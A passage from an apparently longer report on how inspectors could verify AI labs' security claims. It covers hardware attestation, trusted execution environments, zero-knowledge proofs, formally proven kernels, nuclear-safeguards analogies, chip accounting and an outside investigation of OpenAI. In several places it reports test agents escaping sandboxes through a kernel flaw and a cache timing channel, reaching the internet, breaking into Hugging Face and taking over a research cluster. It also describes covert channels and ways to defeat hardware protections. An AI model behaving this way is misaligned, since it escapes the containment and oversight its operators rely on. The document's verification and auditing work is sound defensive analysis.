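Volunteers can find only what agents leave in public. When an agent reads a page without posting anything, the visit is recorded in the website's log, which only the site's owner can see. If labs published the internet addresses that their test environments use, a site owner who found one in the log could report it, and the inspector could ask the lab for its own record of the same minute.

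## What hardware attestation and mathematical proof can show

An inspector who reads a firewall's log, or watches an administrator export its rules, assumes that the firewall is running the software the lab named. Attestation tests that assumption by having a chip inside the machine sign a statement about which software the machine has loaded. Mathematical proof addresses a separate risk, that the named software contains an undiscovered flaw.

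### How attestation works

Attestation starts in the factory, where the maker builds a secret key into the chip. The chip can sign statements with the key, but nobody should be able to extract the key itself. The maker publishes what outsiders need to check these signatures, so anyone can tell a genuine chip's statement from a forgery.

When the machine starts, the chip takes fingerprints of the software as it loads, beginning with the lowest-level code. These fingerprints work like the ones in an append-only log. The inspector then sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs the fingerprints, the security settings and the random number together. The inspector checks the signature and confirms that the random number matches the one just sent, since otherwise the lab could reuse an old signed statement. Finally, the inspector compares the fingerprints with the published values for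 the software the lab claims to run.

If the lab publishes the expected fingerprint but keeps the code secret, a match shows only that the machine is running something the lab chose. A match shows much more if the inspector can read the source code, build the program from it and get the same fingerprint. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes such an arrangement for AI services that promise not to see their customers' prompts. Public logs keep the signed statements and code changes, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian company Cohere plans to publish all the software behind one such service so that auditors can confirm it does not log, export or leak data.

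Attestation is usually part of confidential computing, which also encrypts a program's memory while it runs. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The host machine's administrator can start and stop a TEE but should not be able to read or alter its contents.

A lab could protect its weights by encrypting them and releasing the key only to machines with an approved attestation. A thief who copied the file would also need the key. The company OPAQUE published an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware in September 2026. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

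### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded specific code with specific settings. That is much better evidence than a screenshot, and it would expose an administrator who had swapped the firewall's software before the visit. If the inspector has read the attested code and it can send data to only one address, the lab can't secretly run a version on that machine that sends data elsewhere.

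Attested code may still have flaws. If OpenAI's package server had supported attestation in June 2026, the signature would have confirmed that it was running the expected product, which had flaws that even its maker did not know about. The fingerprint is also taken at launch, so it does not change if an intruder later takes over the running program.

A chip also cannot detect a second cable in the next rack, like the consultant's line at Davis-Besse, or another copy of the weights on an unattested server.

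Even the machine's location is uncertain, because the signature shows that a genuine chip answered, but not that it was the one in front of the inspector. A crude but useful test would be to switch off the machine and see whether the answers stop. An inspector would also want to know that a production machine had debug mode off. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, turned it on for some of their measurements because confidential mode otherwise hides the timing details they wanted.

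### Attestable Audits

Labs don't like giving auditors their weights, and auditors don't like giving labs their test questions, which a lab could use to train the model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which both sides load their material into a trusted execution environment (TEE) and only the score comes out.

The TEE starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates a new public and private key pair. It publishes an attestation that ties the public key to that software. The lab checks the attestation and encrypts its model with the public key, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions. Only the TEE can decrypt them. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that hostile code from the lab or the auditor can't tamper with the result, and then signs a statement containing the score and the fingerprints of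 the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model in another TEE, each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts on each of three tests, covering knowledge questions, summarising and toxic conversation. The TEE had no GPU and little memory, so they rounded the weights to 4 bits. For comparison, they also ran the rounded model on ordinary processors and a more precise version on a GPU.

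| | TEE | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, a 500-token answer takes about four and a half minutes in the TEE and two and a half seconds on the GPU. Nearly all of the delay comes from running without a GPU. The TEE itself reduced speed by about 10 percent, but it also needed a larger rented machine, which roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their own prices put the TEE at about 48 times, and the lower figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without the TEE. They expect a version on suitable GPUs to have an overhead as low as fivefold.

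Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype is Amazon. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would make a false score harder to produce, but a single broken TEE would leak both sides' secrets. Someone might also reconstruct parts of the model by sending it many prompts, which the design doesn't prevent.

An inspector could adapt the design for scoring toxic answers to search records that the lab won't hand over. The lab would load its flow logs into the TEE, the inspector would load a search program, and the only output would be the number of connections to undeclared addresses. The lab would still choose which logs to load, so the inspector would need the daily fingerprints to confirm that the logs were complete.

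### Does it work for the largest models?

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met in California to discuss how outsiders could verify claims about AI systems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of the meeting by the research organisation FAR.AI, says current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for training or running the most powerful models at scale, because their weights take up several terabytes.

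That judgement is becoming outdated, at least for running models. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that confidential computing did not work across several GPUs. A year later Asad and Grunseid measured its performance on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, using models of up to 397 billion weights. They compared each run with an identical one without the protection. A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed, while standard software in unsuitable configurations lost 30 to 40 percent. Most of the remaining slowdown came from encrypting traffic between chips, so training, which involves a lot of this traffic, lost 10 to 13 percent.

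Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits if the measured slowdown is small. They also assumed the protection was secure and measured only how much it slowed the system. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested an older chip and also found a fairly stable loss of speed, though the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on.

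Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total, so the 2-terabyte example model from earlier sections would not fit and would need a second server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, but they expect it to be harder to protect efficiently.

Newer hardware avoids this by treating a whole rack as one protected machine. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA now lists it as available. A 2-terabyte model spread over 72 GPUs takes up about 28 gigabytes on each, far less than the 183 gigabytes usable on a B200. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* also describes a design for corporate data centres that NVIDIA says supports frontier models.

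At least one seller already offers a very large model on attested GPUs. Phala's *MoonshotAI* (2026) lists Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, as available on them since 29 July, with signed evidence that customers can check. The listing gives no speeds. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing a similar kind of private inference.

None of this amounts to a demonstration on a frontier training run, which spreads over many racks. There the workshop's verdict still stands.

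The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them. Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. The chips may not have been at fault, since a prompt can pass through other systems before it reaches the protected machine, but a customer who had checked only the chip's signature would have had no warning.

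### The lab owns the hardware

Confidential computing is mainly a product for cloud customers, protecting their data from the cloud company's software and administrators, most of whom never go near the server. In an inspection, the suspect is the machine's owner, whose staff can physically work on it at any hour and practise attacks on identical machines elsewhere.

In 2025 researchers showed that physical access to a server can undermine some of the guarantees of confidential computing. Cloud services, AI, finance and defence contractors rely heavily on this technology, according to *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*, a Georgia Tech notice about one of these results.

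The manufacturers did not dispute the finding. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work did not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type were out of scope. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. AMD had responded to an earlier report in the same way that September, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025).

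These answers are defensible to a cloud customer, but they matter a great deal to an inspector because researchers sometimes promise more protection than the manufacturers do. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop physical attackers, and Asad and Grunseid list a person with physical access among the threats confidential computing addresses. Intel and AMD both exclude at least some of those attacks from what their products cover.

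Inspectors must also trust the hardware's maker. Whoever controls the maker's signing keys could produce false statements, and a foreign inspector may suspect that the maker's government could demand this. Outside researchers also can't easily rule out design flaws. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary and detailed specifications as scarce.

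How much this weakens attestation depends on whom the inspector suspects. If the concern is an engineer's mistake or an intruder working over the network, physical attacks are hardly relevant and a valid signature is strong evidence. A company that tampered with its own chips to deceive an auditor would be committing fraud, probably with several employees knowing about it. A government that wanted to break a treaty might well accept that risk. The AViD summary describes attestations from inside an adversary's data centre as likely to be insufficient on their own against states, and suggests adding enclosures that prevent or record tampering. Inspectors would then rely partly on seals and cameras instead of the chip.

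### Separate, simpler devices

Cankaya, who proposed the network taps between rival states discussed in the section on logs, would stop looking for a chip that both sides trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip in a way that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to detect. Nuclear arms-control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and according to Cankaya they failed for all but extremely minimal chips.

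In Cankaya's design, each side brings a device it built itself and trusts only that device. A third party supplies another. All three sit in a sealed room at the lab and receive the same data through optical splitters. Each device checks the data separately, and a verdict leaves the room only if all three match. To get a false verdict out, a cheater would have to compromise all three devices in the same way at the same time.

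Checking an AI computation takes a powerful processor, and powerful processors are the hardest to trust. Cankaya therefore splits the job between two devices. A small, trusted device sends the inputs to a fast, untrusted one, which repeats the computation without seeing the lab's claimed answer and so can't fake a match. The small device only has to compare the two results, which takes simple circuitry.

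The design also has drawbacks. Devices with shared components may share a vulnerability, so they need separate supply chains. A dishonest device could leak data one bit at a time by deliberately reporting faults, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Guards would have to watch the room permanently. A company auditor would not need this much protection. A splitter and a locked box of flow records apply the same idea much more cheaply.

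### Proving a computation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for trusted hardware. It lets a lab convince an inspector that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. The lab does extra calculations alongside the computation to produce the proof, which the inspector can check on any computer. If the lab ran a different computation, the check will almost certainly fail.

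The extra mathematics is slow. In one result that Cankaya cites, a single GPU took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. An inspector could still check a random sample. If 300 computations all pass, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the lab's records are false. Proving all 300 would take that GPU about 67 hours. Proving time seems to grow with roughly the square root of the model's size, so a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as long.

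The proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so matching a chip's output exactly is still an open problem. Standard versions of the proofs also reveal the model's architecture, which a lab may consider secret. The AViD summary predicts that real-time proofs for frontier models will become increasingly plausible within a few years. Even then, proofs of every answer a lab gave its customers would not show whether somebody had copied the weights to a drive.

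### seL4, a kernel with a proof of isolation

An operating system's kernel controls which programs may use which memory and devices. A kernel flaw, like the Linux flaw that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, can let programs that should be separate reach one another.

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, which testing can't do. Engineers specify mathematically what the program should do, then prove that the code does it, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. Klein and colleagues did this for seL4, a small operating system kernel, in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). Murray and colleagues added a proof about isolation in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013).

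The isolation proof concerns a machine whose owner has divided its programs into partitions and listed which partitions may send information to which. Suppose one partition holds model weights, another controls the network card, and the list allows no direct or indirect path from the first to the second. If two runs of the machine start out identical except for the weights, the proof shows that the network partition observes the same things in both, whatever the programs do. This property, called noninterference, means that the network partition can't leak the weights, because nothing it observes depends on them.

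If the list allows a path through a third partition, such as a gateway, the kernel enforces only the list, and the gateway's software has to control what passes through. Even a perfect kernel in OpenAI's sandbox would have let the agents connect to the package server, because that connection was intended.

Murray and colleagues assume that the hardware works as documented and that the compiler, the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code are correct. They also require that partitions take turns on a fixed schedule, that devices do not write directly to memory, and that only the timer can interrupt the processor.

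Timing is the most important gap. The proof covers what a program can read from memory, but not how long the reading takes. Programs that share a processor's cache can slow each other down, so one program can send another a message by slowing it down in a pattern. The seL4 theorem does not rule out a cache channel like the one OpenAI's agents found.

The first proof covered roughly 9,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in Linux. It took about 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The isolation proof took about four more person-years.

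### Proofs for 123 software libraries

AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, from 22 October 2026, describes a project with a partner called Theorem. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. In some cases it first had to patch bugs it had found. An inspector can accept the proofs without trusting Claude or Anthropic, because a program checks each step. But the inspector still has to read what each proof states, because it may prove less than its title suggests.

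One of the published results is that single-threaded test programs (ones that do one thing at a time) built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is useful because attackers often break into systems through memory errors. But it is a much weaker property than the one Murray and colleagues proved for seL4, so the 123 libraries can't be compared directly with the 20 person-years of work on seL4.

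A proof that a data centre is isolated would have to go much further. It would have to cover programs that run in parallel, on inputs of any size, and show where information can flow, as well as that nothing crashes. A program with no memory errors will still send weights to the wrong address if somebody configures it to, and the open connection at Irregular was a configuration mistake. The proof would also have to cover the operating systems, GPU drivers, network switches and the small computers that restart servers remotely, and much of that software is secret. Even a proof covering all of it would rest on assumptions about the building, such as that the plan shows every cable and that nobody carries out a drive.

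Small devices at the boundary are a more realistic target for proof. Cankaya cites an experimental device that checks a processor's work before letting any output leave. Its design is only 3,543 lines long and simple enough for formal proof. A lab could similarly prove that the gateway enforcing its egress limit lets out no more than the permitted amount of data in any hour. The inspector could rerun the proof on their own computer, read its assumptions and use attestation to confirm that the gateway is running the proven code. Someone would still have to trace the cables to make sure that all outgoing traffic passes through the gateway.

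## Undeclared copies and changes between visits

Even a thorough test of a declared system won't detect a second copy of the weights on a server in another building, or a new cable that an engineer plugs in the day after the inspector leaves.

Nuclear inspectors have worked on similar problems since the 1970s. A state may have uranium it never declared, or may divert its declared stock as soon as the inspectors leave. The methods they use carry over fairly well to computer chips, but much less well to data.

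### Why weights are harder to account for than uranium

Uranium and plutonium are rare, heavy and radioactive, so inspectors can weigh and detect them with instruments. If a plant declares 100 kilograms of plutonium and the inspectors measure 100 kilograms, they know none of the declared plutonium is missing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms-control verification depends on physical measurements like these, which trained experts can check independently.

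Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who finds the weights on the declared server learns nothing about other copies. The file's fingerprint would confirm that it is the right model, but every copy has the same fingerprint. Making a spare copy takes only a drive and, for the 2-terabyte example model, about five and a half hours.

Even an honest lab has many copies of a model. The example model needs two eight-GPU servers to run, so a lab serving it to customers on 100,000 GPUs would have about 6,250 copies in memory, and one more would be hard to notice.

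*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, calls it "extremely difficult" to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data. Even if a lab opens every building the inspector names, it can't easily prove that there are no others. Inspectors in this position usually start from what the other side has declared, look for contradictions, and track something that exists only in limited amounts. Most of the published proposals for AI count chips because the supply of chips that run the weights is limited, while copies of the weights are practically unlimited.

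### Declared stocks, seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA reported more than 3,000 field verification activities for 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

Under the nuclear verification system described in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), each state must report how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count the containers, tip them to test their weight, and measure a random sample more precisely. They take enough measurements to have a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

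Even a false declaration is more useful to inspectors than silence, because they can check its details against other records. Syria told the agency that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as filtering acid. Inspectors could similarly challenge a lab that declared ten storage systems if its suppliers had billed it for twelve.

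Between visits, inspectors rely on seals that show whether anyone has opened the containers of material, and on cameras trained on the containers. If the seals are intact and nobody appears on the recordings, the last count still holds. Inspectors also fit the cameras with devices that show whether anyone has tampered with them.

A seal on a server rack would show whether someone had opened the door, for example to attach a drive or a cable. It would not show whether an administrator had changed a firewall rule or copied a file over the network, since both can be done remotely. Technicians regularly open racks to replace failed parts, so the lab would need a procedure for breaking and renewing seals in view of an inspector or a camera.

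Nuclear inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the goal for highly enriched uranium is to detect the diversion of roughly one bomb's worth within a month. A thief with suitable hardware can run copied weights the same day, without any such processing, so even monthly visits would come too late to prevent misuse.

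Unannounced visits help catch long-lasting violations. If a lab left a forbidden cable connected for one week in every four, inspectors who came on four randomly chosen days would have about a 68 percent chance of finding it. But if the lab made a single copy that took five and a half hours, four one-day visits a year would have only about a 1 percent chance of coinciding with it. Even the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice, which would remove most of the surprise.

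Inspectors' records also become outdated when they lose access. In a resolution, the board of the IAEA (2026) complained that inspectors had been unable for nearly a year to verify uranium that Iran had previously declared. If they regain access, they can at least weigh the uranium that remains. An inspector locked out of a data centre for a year could count the chips on returning, but could not tell how many times someone had copied the model's weights.

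### What changed after Iraq

Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons at secret sites while the IAEA was inspecting its declared ones. The programme came to light in 1991. The inspectors had missed it because their agreements were designed for known facilities and gave them very little power to look for others. The usual explanation for these limits is that the negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find any secret sites, but Baker found little documentary evidence for this.

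Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that many states have adopted. A state that adopts it must report more activities, such as manufacturing centrifuges, and inspectors may visit the sites at 24 hours' notice. With some restrictions, they may also go to any other location in the country and wipe surfaces with a cloth to pick up traces of nuclear material.

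These powers worked in Iran. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors visited three undeclared locations and found man-made uranium particles at all three, according to the head of the IAEA. The agency was still asking Iran for an explanation in 2025.

Copying a file leaves no physical residue for an inspector to find. An inspector with the right to enter any building could look for undeclared servers and the power and cooling equipment that large numbers of them need, but would probably miss a copy on a drive in a desk drawer. The inspector would also have to know which building to enter. Baker concludes that the IAEA can't do without tips from national intelligence agencies. An inspector of AI labs would probably depend on tips too, perhaps from the employee who was asked to make the copy.

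The IAEA is cautious about ruling out undeclared material, even in states where an Additional Protocol gives it wider powers. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), which reproduces the agency's findings for 2024, lists 137 states with both a full inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In another 61, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. Nuclear inspectors can look for a radioactive substance, yet they reached the stronger conclusion for only a little over half of these states. If an inspector certified after one visit that an AI lab had no undeclared copies, that conclusion would deserve some suspicion.

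### Instruments that neither side trusts

Inspectors need equipment, and each side has reason to distrust the other's. The host fears that a visitor's camera or sensor will collect more than agreed, while the inspector fears that a device supplied by the host will report that everything is in order whatever happens.

Under START, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides handled this mainly through procedure. The host escorted the inspectors, checked their equipment and provided some of it. The inspectors could check the instruments for sabotage by testing them on a standard with a known value.

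Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states could go further and design verification methods for AI together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification. The states could also publish the designs and pay outsiders who find flaws, because even a great power's own engineers may miss some.

Random selection makes rigging riskier for the host. The host supplies a batch of identical devices, and the inspector chooses one to use and several to take apart in a laboratory. If the host has rigged one device in ten, there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspector will use it. If the host has rigged five of the ten and the inspector dismantles three, there is about an 8 percent chance that all three are clean. Cankaya wants the optical parts of AI monitoring equipment to be easy to swap for this reason, so that either side can send one to a laboratory at short notice. The method fails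 if the laboratory can't recognise the sabotage, which is a serious problem with advanced chips.

Some devices protect the host's secrets by revealing only a yes or a no. One called CIVET analyses the radiation from a nuclear warhead, which could reveal the weapon's design, and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. It runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. A similar device, TRIS, uses custom hardware that performs only one logical operation. This simplicity makes the devices easier to trust, but it also limits them to the question they were designed to answer. Deciding whether a file contains model weights, or whether an AI's work broke a rule, takes far more computing than checking whether a radiation reading matches a template.

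### Keeping the weights in a few known places

Most of the detailed proposals for how states could inspect each other's AI come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, and from groups at RAND and Oxford. MIRI wants states to agree not to build superintelligence prematurely, so it has an interest in showing that such an agreement can be verified.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how to monitor every running copy of a model. They think one promising approach is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, then monitor that data centre closely. Inspectors could then watch a few buildings instead of searching worldwide for copies.

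This works only from the day the guarding begins. A lab saves many intermediate versions of a model during training, and engineers may have moved some of them to other machines before an inspector arrives. For a model that already exists, the inspector has to rely on the lab's records and its word that there are no other copies. For a new model, the inspector would need to be there before training starts.

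Harack and colleagues describe how a guarded site could still receive files. A courier brings the encrypted data, and the decryption key arrives separately, so a thief who copies the drive on the way can't read it. They assume that inspectors have already checked that the equipment inside can't communicate in any other way, and that guards control who and what goes in. American and Soviet monitors once kept a similar watch around the clock at three missile plants, but they had to check only objects large enough to hold a missile, whereas guards at a data centre would be looking for something that fits in a pocket. A later treaty dropped the arrangement at the missile plants, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

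Encryption could make spare copies less dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that security features in AI chips, or devices attached to them, might make it possible to verify that every copy is encrypted and that only other monitored chips can decrypt it. Inspectors would then worry less about where the copies were and more about who could get the keys.

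Cankaya also describes a way to check that a machine holds no hidden copy. The inspector fills all its memory and disks with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the answers. A machine that had secretly kept 2 terabytes of weights would have no room for 2 terabytes of the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere would take longer. Filling the working memory of a group of several hundred AI chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. This could help when a lab retires a server or hands one over for another purpose. But to Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has shown that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's, so for now somebody might have to disconnect the machine first.

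### Accounting for chips and their work

A copy on a drive does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips and their supply chain instead of hunting for secret data centres, which they expect to be hard to find. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they are made. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes visits modelled on START, in which inspectors would count the chips in each data centre, examine them for tampering, audit security and install cameras, mainly to show that the chips stay where they are.

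The inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. The lab declares which jobs used those hours, and the inspectors check a sample of the jobs, for example by repeating parts of them. If the checked jobs account for nearly all the chip-hours, too few are left for a large secret project.

The margin of error limits this method. If 1 percent of the chip-hours remain unexplained, that equals 1,000 chips running all month, enough to run about 60 copies of the example model. To rule out even one undeclared copy, inspectors would have to explain all but 0.016 percent. Baker and colleagues accept this limit and restrict their analysis to uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computing. They admit that small-scale use of a frontier model could also be dangerous.

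They divide the task into checking that declared uses are what the lab says they are, that known data centres have no unexplained use, and that nobody has hidden chips elsewhere. For each check, they list six largely independent sources of evidence. The three technical sources are features built into the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power consumption. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Their framework does not necessarily cover rules on a company's general cybersecurity, so a state could pass every check on its computing while its weights were poorly protected against theft.

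### Inspectors who stay

Permanent monitoring is the most direct answer to changes between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would have states accept continuous verification, including by on-site inspectors, at every declared cluster of AI chips. If the available methods could not establish that the chips were not being used for prohibited work, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The draft compares this with American slaughterhouses, which can't operate unless a government inspector is present.

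Harack and colleagues expect to need fewer people. Inspectors would work intensively while a site was being set up, then return at random times, when they were suspicious, or when the owner wanted to change the equipment. Between visits, cameras, microphones and vibration sensors would watch for tampering. Harack and colleagues say that most such measures would not affect the owner's security, because they detect tampering without revealing what a machine is computing. That seems optimistic for cameras, which also record who works there and when.

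Cankaya would have inspectors continuously monitor who enters, what equipment they touch, any suspicious radio signals or sounds, the cables of the network taps and the outer perimeter, but check seals and optical parts only in random samples. Cankaya doesn't rely on seals and cameras alone against a state, because nobody knows all the ways a state could defeat them. Each inspection team would include people from different backgrounds who watch one another, to protect the host.

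Cankaya argues that a state cheating secretly is easier to stop than an open attacker, because it has to get past every check, while inspectors need to catch it only once. This is a good argument about secret training, because training takes months and gives inspectors many chances to detect it. The argument is weaker for stolen weights, because a thief needs only one successful copy and catching the thief later does not undo the theft.

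### How soon, and at what price

| Measure | Published estimate of readiness | What it could show about a spare copy |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Immediately, if states grant access (Scher and Thiergart) | Nothing about storage; it limits the chips available to run the copy |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation needed (Baker and colleagues) | That it exists, if someone who knows about it talks |
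| Secure processors added to existing AI chips | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) | Whether a monitored chip has loaded it |
| Network taps with random checks | Weeks or months to deploy is the aim, but parts are still unbuilt (Cankaya) | That it left, or was used, over a monitored cable |
| Verifying rules on data-centre computing | Not possible today; possible after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) | Large-scale use at known sites |

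The groups broadly agree that methods needing only people and access could start soon, while most of the technical ones need years of research. Baker and colleagues warn that until that research makes substantial progress, a state could probably get around the technical measures. Harack and colleagues' five-year figure also depends on effort that states have not yet committed. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. It also reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

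Cost may be less of an obstacle to visits than to monitoring hardware. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimated in 2023 that the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear inspection. Monitoring hardware could cost much more. Cankaya's ideal is for it to cost 1 percent of the value of the equipment it monitors. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be $100 million, or two-thirds of what the IAEA spent on verification worldwide in 2022.

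Secrecy is a harder objection, because a state may refuse inspection for reasons unrelated to cheating. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security forces would help foreign powers attack him. Militaries may likewise refuse to reveal where their AI chips are. Baker replies that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Those disclosures covered locations, but monitoring equipment inside an AI data centre would be much closer to the secrets themselves. Harack and colleagues concede that the steady flow of information needed for verification gives attackers new ways in.

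Baker and colleagues add that a verification system could concentrate information and power with whoever runs it. They would limit it to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

The IAEA's inspection powers grew over time. At first it covered little more than research reactors, and states would once have considered an unannounced visit an unacceptable breach of sovereignty. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI, with methods and legal authority that states can quickly extend. The IAEA had to negotiate for wider powers after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, which is a reason to include that authority from the start.

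## Who inspects, what access they get and what they may publish

IAEA inspectors enter nuclear plants under agreements that governments have signed. Nobody has a comparable right to enter an AI lab, so most outsiders who have got in so far were invited, on terms they negotiated with the lab. The best-documented example is METR and Redwood Research's visit to OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

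### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026 METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, what the agents did and why, and whether they had hidden their actions or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR answered that it had, because impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI gives the same explanation, and it may well be right, but readers should know that OpenAI requested the question.

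The original plan gave the investigators two days on site. In their first report to OpenAI, they questioned how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they complained that the data were incomplete, and they returned on 15 and 16 August and received a much fuller set of transcripts. If they had published after the original two days, they would have relied on a selection that OpenAI had made.

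The investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not fetch it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI's filters against hacking hindered the analysis until the company switched them off for the investigators.

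OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the two events that matter most for isolation, the agents' first internet access in May and their takeover of a research cluster on 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. METR and Redwood studied how the agents behaved. They did not certify that OpenAI's sandboxes were isolated before or after the repairs, so their report is not evidence of isolation.

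METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the visit, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR stated on the front page that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Other inspectors could include a similar statement so that readers know whether the missing passages matter without seeing them.

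METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI also shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own staff were still working out what had happened. METR argued that bringing in outsiders early was very valuable and that the visit set an excellent precedent.

Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, drew attention to the source of the credits. They seem the lesser problem, because METR used them up on the investigation. METR's dependence on OpenAI's goodwill is more serious, as METR admitted. It needs good relations with AI companies and knew that its report might discourage them from inviting investigators again. METR stands by its conclusions, but this concern affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, so a lab can get a gentler report without asking for one.

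### Four levels of assurance

In their January 2026 paper on auditing AI companies, Brundage and colleagues tried to standardise how far an audit's conclusion can be trusted. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) ties the auditor's confidence to the time and access the auditor had.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | One system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | $300,000–600,000 |
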